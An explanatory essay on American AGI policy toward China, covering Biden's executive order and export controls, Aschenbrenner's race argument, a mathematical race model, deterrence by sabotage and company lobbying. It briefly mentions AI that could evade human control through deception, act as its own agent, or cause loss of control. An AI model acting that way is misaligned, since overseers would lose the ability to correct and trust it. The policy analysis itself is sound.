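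On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It required companies to report to the government any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected it from theft, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as genetic sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second had to report those too. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

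Compute, the computing power used to train a model, is a rough indicator of its ability. Researchers had found that language models improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute and data. Because a company knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, a compute threshold lets a government ask questions before there is a finished model to test.

Independent estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the order probably covered no model on the market when Biden signed it. He was regulating the next generation of models on the expectation that they would arrive soon and might be dangerous. The order's definition of a risky model included any that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

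The number 10^26 had no special scientific meaning, though, and a fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve, because developers can get the same ability from less compute. A dangerous model may then fall below the threshold while a larger, harmless one exceeds it. The Commerce Department could revise the threshold for this reason.

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is the clearest example from that year of an expectation about future AI leading to a requirement for companies. Rivalry with China doesn't explain the requirement, because it applied to American firms. However, it mostly meant paperwork for them, and the administration was guarding against particular dangerous abilities rather than AGI itself. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

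### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, a year after the executive order, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. It was his administration's most complete statement of AI security policy, and its orders covered most of what a frontier developer needs.

Biden first addressed the resources needed to develop AI. He told the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to plan their new computing facilities with large AI models in mind. Intelligence officials had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain, including chips, and the most likely ways a foreign power could disrupt them. The White House and the Energy Department were to speed up permits for the clean energy, transmission lines and fibre-optic cables that data centres would need. The departments that handle visas and immigration were to use all their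 legal authority to bring in foreign experts quickly.

Biden also made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, act harmfully on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The Energy Department and the National Security Agency would run classified tests for nuclear and cyber dangers.

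The Biden administration also wanted to keep foreign spies out of AI laboratories. It told the intelligence agencies to give higher priority to intelligence on foreign operations against American AI companies and to pass on timely warnings. The government did not take over the companies' security or require them to meet a military standard.

Much of this would have made sense without any expectation of AGI. The country needed electricity and engineers for ordinary AI, and a rival could profit from stealing any valuable model. The instruction to test whether AI could automate AI development was more closely tied to AGI, because it addressed the self-improvement that the dominance doctrine predicts. But Biden ordered a test for that ability, not a programme to build it. The following month, a congressional advisory commission called for such a programme, a Manhattan Project for AGI.

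When Sullivan summarized the memorandum on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in mid-2025, he emphasized adoption most. He said America led at the frontier but was "behind the curve" in using AI for national security, and that agencies had to move faster. The memorandum thus combined preparation for a possible leap in AI with a fairly ordinary effort to get officials to use new software. The testing and security orders are the strongest evidence that it reflected beliefs about AGI, but even they required little sacrifice, since companies took part voluntarily and Biden couldn't appropriate new money by memorandum.

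In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. It guarded against existing AI as much as against anything more advanced.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration published its most ambitious controls. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion applied to nearly the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers:

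| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 top chips per country up to 2027, with more for approved data centres that met security standards |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Almost none |

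Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards a country's limit. Large American cloud companies could build abroad under a general approval, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. The bureau also controlled the export of unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the executive order. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run a copy of it. The bureau had not restricted them before, although Transformer lists them among the targets of the October 2022 rule.

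Critics thought the framework would drive customers to China. In *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*, Mathis quotes the analyst Karl Freund, who warned that Chinese chips might become the "best and perhaps only choice" for developers in Africa, South America or Asia. Nvidia and the European Union also objected. Nvidia had sales to lose, but the objection does not depend on its motives, because a slower Chinese chip may be good enough when American chips are scarce.

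Of all Biden's measures, this one is the hardest to explain without an expectation of very powerful AI. Smuggling through third countries was a real problem that could justify security standards and limits on suspicious buyers, but it can't explain why American companies had to keep half their computing power at home. Sullivan's reasons were partly economic. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that he didn't want America to depend on foreign compute as it had once depended on foreign oil, but he also wanted the largest training runs to happen in the United States. Limiting Poland's supply of chips makes more sense if compute will soon decide the balance of power than if AI is just another industry.

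The framework would have meant giving up many sales and the goodwill of friendly countries placed in its second tier. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, after Biden had left office. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The framework is good evidence of what Biden's officials had come to believe, but not of whether they would have stood by that belief once sales fell and friendly countries objected.

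### What the insiders said later

Most of the evidence that AGI mattered from the beginning comes from what officials said as they left office or afterward. Three days before leaving, Sullivan called Axios to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He had given no such warning in his September 2022 speech.

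His fuller account on The Cognitive Revolution is more careful than either. He said officials had to plan for "a distinct possibility" of transformative AI within a couple of years, but he did not think it certain even by 2030. He found it hard to think in terms of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. He said the "original impetus" for the chip controls was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input it could use against the United States, and that generative AI then "made us think differently" about which goods to control. The bureau's stated reasons changed in the same way between 2022 and 2023, which is a good reason to believe him on this point.

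Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was more direct about AGI, telling the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within the next few years. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit them. He expected them to bring great economic, military and intelligence advantages, so he considered it fundamental that the United States should lead. In a 2020 paper for CSET, he had described computing power as one of three ingredients of AI, with data and algorithms, and discussed export controls as a way to limit a rival's supply of chips. He therefore had the policy in mind two years before the rule, and his argument did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

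Memories like these are weaker evidence than documents from the time. Everyone interviewed in 2025 had seen ChatGPT and its successors, and people easily remember having expected what later happened. Former officials may also want to look farsighted, and some still have a stake in the policy. Chhabra, for example, explained the case for export controls in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* as a representative of Anthropic, which supports them. The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that former Biden officials' objections to later chip sales to China depend on superintelligence being close. If that is right, these officials also have a reason now to describe the controls as a response to the prospect of superintelligence.

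But the documents are also an incomplete record of officials' motives. The bureau had to justify its rule under export law, where nuclear weapons and missiles are established grounds for control, and a forecast of AGI would have been unusual in the Federal Register. An official could have sincerely cited military modernisation and still have worried more about something else, such as AGI.

The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan gathered officials from across the government to work through how an AI arms race with China might unfold, "possibly even the arrival of AGI". If AGI was on the agenda before the chip controls came out that October, at least some senior officials were planning for it when they wrote them. The Verge doesn't give the month of the exercise, and the results are classified.

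## 2024–2025: the case that the first country to reach AGI wins

Biden's officials wanted the largest possible lead over China in chips, but said little in public about how that lead would matter if AGI arrived. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* that the lead could decide whether democracy survived. The essay is probably the best-known statement of the dominance doctrine.

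### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AGI is near. Aschenbrenner expected it around 2027.
2. AGI then speeds up AI research. Large numbers of AI researchers work on improving AI, and superintelligence follows about a year later, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*.
3. The country in the lead at that point gains a decisive advantage over its rivals.
4. The American government must therefore take charge of the effort and protect it from spies.

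Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on the claim that faster research would lead to military supremacy. In his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he supports this claim with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He reasons that if superintelligent researchers could do a century of military research in under a decade, a lead of one to three years would give the same advantage. He thinks such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

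He also argues that a large lead would be safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months during the acceleration to make sure its systems obeyed it, while a country two months ahead could not. He dismisses a treaty as unstable, since either side could gain a huge edge by secretly breaking it. He would rather offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win.

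Aschenbrenner advised Americans to assume that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would try to build AGI, though he did not claim that it was already trying. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI." He argued that China could make adequate chips, had built about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and could easily steal whatever else it needed from poorly guarded laboratories. The assumption is defensible as a precaution, but a Chinese official who read that America "must win" would have a new reason to start racing.

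### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The request, made in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These thresholds are very different, so even a fully funded programme would have had no clear finishing point.

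The commissioners wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry a "DX rating", its highest supply priority, which obliges manufacturers to fill orders with that rating before others.

Their evidence showed that China was investing heavily but that the United States was ahead. State-led investment in China's chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014, and about 50 companies were developing AI models. But Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, thought Chinese AI companies trailed their American peers by at least two years. However, some analysts judged that by June 2024 two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4, which was then 15 months old.

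None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI rather than to lead a valuable industry. Tsai's estimate implies that the United States already had about the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner considered healthy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless said publicly that China was racing towards AGI. Another, Michael Kuiken, gave a more careful reason for the programme. He told Axios in February 2025 that when he proposed it, he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for a warning from the intelligence agencies.

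By the three-part test, this proposal is stronger evidence of belief in AGI than the Biden administration's measures. The commissioners gave AGI as their reason in advance, and ordinary rivalry would be unlikely to produce a programme devoted to AGI. Giving AI companies priority would also delay other defence orders. But the commissioners were advisers, so they would not have to accept those delays themselves.

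Kuiken said they had left the method largely to the executive branch. Congress's next steps were much smaller. In December 2025 it ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. AGORA's summary of the law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), says the committee must meet quarterly, assess where AI and America's adversaries are heading, and report by 31 January 2027. The committee must also plan for AGI, which, as Lawfare points out, the law does not define. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon, also to study and prepare for AGI.

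Military writers also took up the idea of a race. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win the AGI race and survive it.

### Is there a finish line?

Forecasters still disagree about Aschenbrenner's 2027 date for AGI. In the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the essay's forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

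The argument treats AGI as a finish line, but governments that define AGI differently could disagree about whether anyone had won. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that AGI may not emerge at a distinct moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. If so, the race has no obvious point at which the leader could safely slow down.

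Aschenbrenner can reply that only the acceleration of research matters, whatever one calls the system that causes it. That is a better version of his argument, but it depends on how large the acceleration is. At ten times today's pace, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about the gap he sees between the coalition and Iraq, but at one and a half times today's pace it equals only three. Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and a new weapon would still need factories and field trials. Aschenbrenner acknowledges such constraints but expects them to matter little.

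### Copying and slow adoption

A lead is also worth less if rivals can copy it. Aschenbrenner himself thinks a spy could pass on the essential methods behind a model in a one-hour call, and that a thief with a copy of an automated researcher could start their own acceleration. The United States would then keep its lead only as long as it kept its methods and models secret. Stokes, who doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

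Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, though, and a country with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies. Chip controls therefore have a purpose even if secrets leak, and the country with more computing power may benefit more than the country that reached AGI first.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects that inventing a technology matters less than spreading it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions most benefited the countries that applied general-purpose technologies across their whole economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States gained more because it spread machine-based production widely and trained many engineers to use it. On this view, a country could build AGI first and still fall behind one with better technical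 training and firms more willing to adopt it.

The historical evidence supports Ding, but his cases involve technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI that could install itself, write the necessary software and train its users might spread faster. Its spread would still depend on armed forces buying new equipment and electricity companies building power lines. Slow adoption is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive, but a weaker reason to doubt that a lead of several years would be.

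A RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that becomes self-reinforcing and permanent rather than temporary. Aschenbrenner tends to assume the permanent kind. He writes that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, which would make the leader's economy far larger than the others within a decade at most. That follows if only the leader grows that fast, but not if other countries start a year later and grow at the same rate.

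### How AGI could change the balance of power

Stokes takes no position on when AGI will arrive. He supposes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would change the contest between Washington and Beijing. He identifies five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over what people around the world read and believe
- new military capabilities
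- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems stop doing what their operators intend
- political effects that follow from these changes, at home and abroad

For any of these mechanisms to increase a country's power, its AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Some of the mechanisms could also weaken the first country to reach AGI. For example, it might be the first to lose control of its systems or to suffer social unrest as people lost their jobs.

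Stokes then divides the future into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI and can still split their money between long-term research and present uses. In the second, one country is close to AGI and the other has to decide whether to interfere. In the third, only one has AGI and the other has to catch up, perhaps by theft. In the fourth, both have it and have to coexist. Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about the second and third phases, which he expects to be short and decisive. Stokes's scheme is deliberately speculative and does not refute him, but it shows how much else must go right before the first country to reach AGI becomes dominant.

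The claim about nuclear weapons is the most extreme part of the decisive-advantage argument. The political scientist James Fearon rejects it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy practically every enemy weapon at the first attempt, in an operation that nobody can rehearse in real conditions. Meanwhile, the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power.

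Fearon cannot rule out inventions that nobody has thought of, and Aschenbrenner relies partly on them. But a president would need great confidence in an untested system before risking several cities on it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so unless AGI solves this problem, the country that comes second can still protect itself from conquest, though it could lose markets and influence.

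### RAND's five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They wanted officials to prepare for AGI even though no one knew when or whether it would come. They warned that it might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", shift national power more broadly, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, act as an agent in its own right, or make the world less stable as countries compete for it.

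Each of these warnings has a serious reply. Fearon's analysis makes a weapon that cancels nuclear deterrence look unlikely, and Ding's makes a broad shift of power look slow. The danger of attacks by non-experts doesn't depend on AGI, and attackers would also need materials and laboratory skill. Fearon, however, considers such attacks a greater threat than war between great powers. Sceptics doubt that AI systems will develop goals that conflict with their operators', but officials can't assume the sceptics are right while specialists disagree.

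Contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection disagree about instability. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments don't know what their rivals' AI can do. She argues that a faster, more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but rivals in a close race have good reason to hide their progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise predicts that racing will increase secrecy and make it harder for Americans and Chinese to work together on safety.

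Winning the race would not solve every problem on the list. A government that got a wonder weapon first would have dealt with one danger, but rushing might have worsened two others: loss of control over AI and a crisis with a frightened rival.

### A mathematical model of the race

Eleven years before the commission's proposal, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled how competition could lead careful people to take large risks. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

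A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.4, and that both know this. Suppose also that enmity is 1, so team B gains nothing if A succeeds. Team B will then give up all its precautions if that lets it win, which would give it a score of 0.4. To stay ahead, team A must also score at least 0.4, so its safety level can be no higher than 0.3, and it wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

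If enmity falls to 0.5, Team A can choose a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.1. Team B could beat that by setting its own safety just below 0.3, for an expected value of about 0.3. But if B lets A win, B has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also comes to 0.3. B no longer benefits from lowering its safety to win, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%.

When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is therefore the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The formula gives these chances of disaster:

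| Gap between the two teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

In this model, a large lead does improve safety, as Aschenbrenner believes, but halving enmity reduces the danger exactly as much as doubling the lead does. A policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity therefore leaves the danger unchanged, which is a concern if the policy is to cut off a rival's chips and announce a Manhattan Project.

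Knowing more about the teams' capabilities also increases the danger in the model. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. The risk rises because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This conflicts with Kreps's case for openness, though Armstrong and colleagues modelled accidents and Kreps is worried about wars that start through miscalculation.

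More teams usually mean more danger as well. In the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, although very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model.

These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that precautions always slow a team down. In practice, some safety work makes an AI system more useful, because customers and militaries want systems that follow instructions. The second is that the first AI ends the race. If the team in second place could still build something valuable, it would have less reason to take risks. The third is that each team knows how much risk it is taking, but no AI company knows this. The percentages show how the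 model's variables affect one another and are not estimates for the United States and China.

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the leader's technology is ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, it is stable for both firms to race or for both to slow down, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour slowing down, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. The model covers only firms, and a government might find it harder to observe a foreign rival's speed.

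*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing leaves less time for safety research. Researchers use today's AI to study how to make the next generation safe. If companies replace each generation twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from it, so they make less progress on safety before AI reaches any given level of capability. A country could offset this by using part of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposes, but it would have to be willing to slow down after years of insisting that every month mattered.

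### Deterrence by sabotage

By December 2025, proposals in the American debate about AGI ranged, according to CNAS, from a Manhattan Project to military pre-emption modelled on nuclear deterrence. The best-known proposal for pre-emption is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

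Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a US Manhattan Project for AGI would be dangerous because China would sabotage it before it could give the United States a decisive advantage. China could begin with spying, go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and then attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, they argued, neither could safely try for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They wanted the great powers to recognise the threat openly, keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and compete in other ways, including by making more chips at home.

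The proposal accounts for China's likely reaction throughout the race, while Aschenbrenner mostly considers it only once the United States has nearly won. But it depends on each side being able to tell when the other is getting too close to superintelligence. A missile launch is visible from space, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look just like one that will produce a better chatbot, so a government could strike too late or attack a harmless project.

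Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a country could avert such attacks. It can protect its data centres so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something that makes restraint more attractive. Threats work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects a rival's AGI to disarm it may attack even if Fearon's analysis is sound.

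Bombing a nuclear power's data centre risks a war that could kill millions, and a government would run that risk only if it thought coming second meant permanent defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's case for deterrence by sabotage therefore depends on Aschenbrenner's claim about decisive advantage, even though they reject his policy. If leaders came to doubt the claim, the threat of sabotage would lose credibility, but there would also be less need for it.

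Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They regard the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as dangerous in itself, and want to make the country's AI industry more resilient. During the Cold War, each superpower had less reason to strike first once the other's forces could survive an attack. Similarly, a country confident that it could absorb sabotage would be under less pressure to launch its own. Mutual sabotage works only while data centres remain vulnerable, so a country can't fully pursue both policies. Resilience depends less than mutual sabotage on detecting a secret breakthrough in time.

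In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is poorly suited to arms control, the traditional alternative. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts, but an army that benefits from concealment has less reason to do so.

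### What war games can show

Nobody has experienced an AGI crisis, so researchers simulate one with role-playing games. In Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and AI companies through several simulated years, choosing what to research and which policies to adopt, while facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

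The game's facilitators found that races between players tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity mattered greatly because a successful theft could wipe out a lead. Unexpected crises could also abruptly change the direction of AI development. These findings fit the objection about copying better than Aschenbrenner's picture of a single country pulling away. They also partly reflect the game's design, since players will steal if the rules make theft easy, and the facilitators helped produce the patterns they reported.

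Games like this are good at revealing gaps in a plan. Players may discover that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre, or that two allies understand an agreement differently. The games can also show how a series of individually reasonable moves can end in war.

The games are much weaker evidence of what real officials would do. A player who orders an attack risks no lives and faces no voters or army chief threatening to resign. The organisers tell players that AGI is coming, while a president would have to decide whether to believe it. An American playing Xi Jinping mainly shows how Americans imagine him. The 43 games are also not independent tests if the same facilitators run them with similar rules.

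In 2022 Jake Sullivan held an exercise on an AI arms race with China that involved serving officials, but its results are classified. CNAS now recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This could show whether officials agree on what would count as a Chinese breakthrough and how they would detect it, but not whether a president would risk nuclear war over one.

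## 2025: company leaders and Trump's industrial strategy

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The page linked to a letter with his five-point plan for winning, Transformer reports. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. Advocates of an AI race now had the president's attention, and most of them had a commercial interest in AI.

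### What five company leaders predicted

Altman wrote that January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Wang expected AGI within two to four years. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta set no date, but wrote in July that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably decide its course. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, treated the date as unimportant in practice because AI was already useful enough to build businesses on.

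Altman, Amodei and Wang all said the United States had to stay ahead of China. Amodei, who gave the most explicit reasoning, wanted tighter export controls. He argued that both countries would have powerful AI if China could get millions of advanced chips, but that the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead if it could not. Huang saw the same rivalry but opposed the controls, which he called a failure in May. He thought America would lead if developers everywhere, including in China, kept building on American chips. Zuckerberg worried less about which country won than about who would control the technology. He wanted each user to have a "personal superintelligence" instead of one central system that did everyone's work.

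They also disagreed about regulation. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous, although two years earlier he had suggested to the Senate that an agency license the most powerful models. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a federal rule requiring companies to disclose how they test their models.

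### Where the forecasts suit the business

OpenAI was losing money and needed investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing, so it had a financial reason to say that AGI was near. Under their contract, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would also lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to confirm any such declaration. But in August Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" and said investors were overexcited about AI, and neither remark would help someone who was only trying to raise money.

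The chip controls Amodei argued for also benefited Anthropic, since they held back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. Testing rules would probably burden Anthropic, which already tested its models, less than rivals that did not. But his position also put him in a public quarrel with Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic uses, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which it expected to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

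Wang's company, Scale AI, sold to the armed forces and had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, according to Transformer. A war for AI supremacy would bring it more work. Yet about six weeks after his advertisement, he and two co-authors published the paper on deterrence by sabotage, which warned that an American bid for dominance would provoke China to attack. In June Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired Wang to lead its work on superintelligence. Zuckerberg's vision of a personal assistant for everyone fits a company that sells smart glasses and advertising. But he was spending Meta's money on it, and he admitted that the company might waste a couple of hundred billion dollars.

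Huang had the most mixed incentives. If the first country with AGI would dominate the rest, the government had a strong reason to keep his chips out of China, so he had a motive to play AGI down. But many of his biggest customers were buying chips because they expected AGI, so he gave up a sales argument by dismissing it.

Altman and Amodei made similar forecasts, but each wanted different policies that suited his own company. Commercial interest therefore explains the policies these leaders asked for better than it explains when they predicted AGI would arrive.

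### From essays to lobbying

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) studies how the two companies talk about AGI by comparing two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett first examines what each essay includes, leaves out and takes for granted, then looks for patterns they share despite their different styles.

He finds four similarities between Altman and Amodei. Both distance themselves from hype before making vast promises. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan. Both present AGI as the next stage of history, although it depends on decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked". Both admit risks without changing their forecasts. And both make their companies seem necessary to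 a good future while leaving out competitors, revenue and investors.

Barkett concludes that the position of these companies, and not just their leaders' personalities, pushes them towards this kind of story. His evidence is thin because he relies on two essays and has no comparable company that told a different story. He accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance between the essays. Close reading also can't show whether anyone believed them.

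In March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both quoted Altman's and Amodei's essays, respectively, in documents they sent to the White House. OpenAI (2025) repeated Altman's line that the world was at "the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity". Anthropic (2025) cited Amodei's essay and borrowed his image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Both companies attached lists of requests, which make it easy to see the commercial interests that Barkett found missing from the essays.

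### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Trump had signed an executive order on 23 January that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. More than 10,000 people and organisations responded to the public consultation, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*.

OpenAI told the White House that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan set goals for 2030 that didn't include AGI, but OpenAI's wording makes the year sound like a Chinese deadline for it. OpenAI also wrote to the White House about people's freedom to "benefit from AGI", but changed this to "benefit from AI as it advances" in its public summary.

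Anthropic instead wrote about "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. It said they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, it said less cautiously that it expected them in "late 2026 or early 2027".

The table compares the companies' main requests with the Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July.

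| Subject | OpenAI, 13 March | Anthropic, 6 March | Action Plan, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Keep Biden's three tiers of countries but move many more into the top tier and end limits per country | Control Nvidia's H20, allow fewer chips to be sold without a licence, and require anti-smuggling agreements | Check where chips end up, enforce controls more strictly, and restrict more parts for chipmaking machines |
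| Energy | Faster permits, new transmission lines, loans, tax credits and priority orders for turbines | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, with faster permits | Faster permits, federal land, and more geothermal and nuclear power |
| Copyright | Let companies train models on copyrighted work as "fair use" | No request | No proposal |
| State law | Shield companies from state rules on frontier models | No request | Steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules, but leave "prudent laws" alone |
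| Testing | Voluntary, with legal protection for companies that take part | Keep the AI Safety Institute, build federal testing, and require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Federal testing of frontier models for security risks, in partnership with developers |

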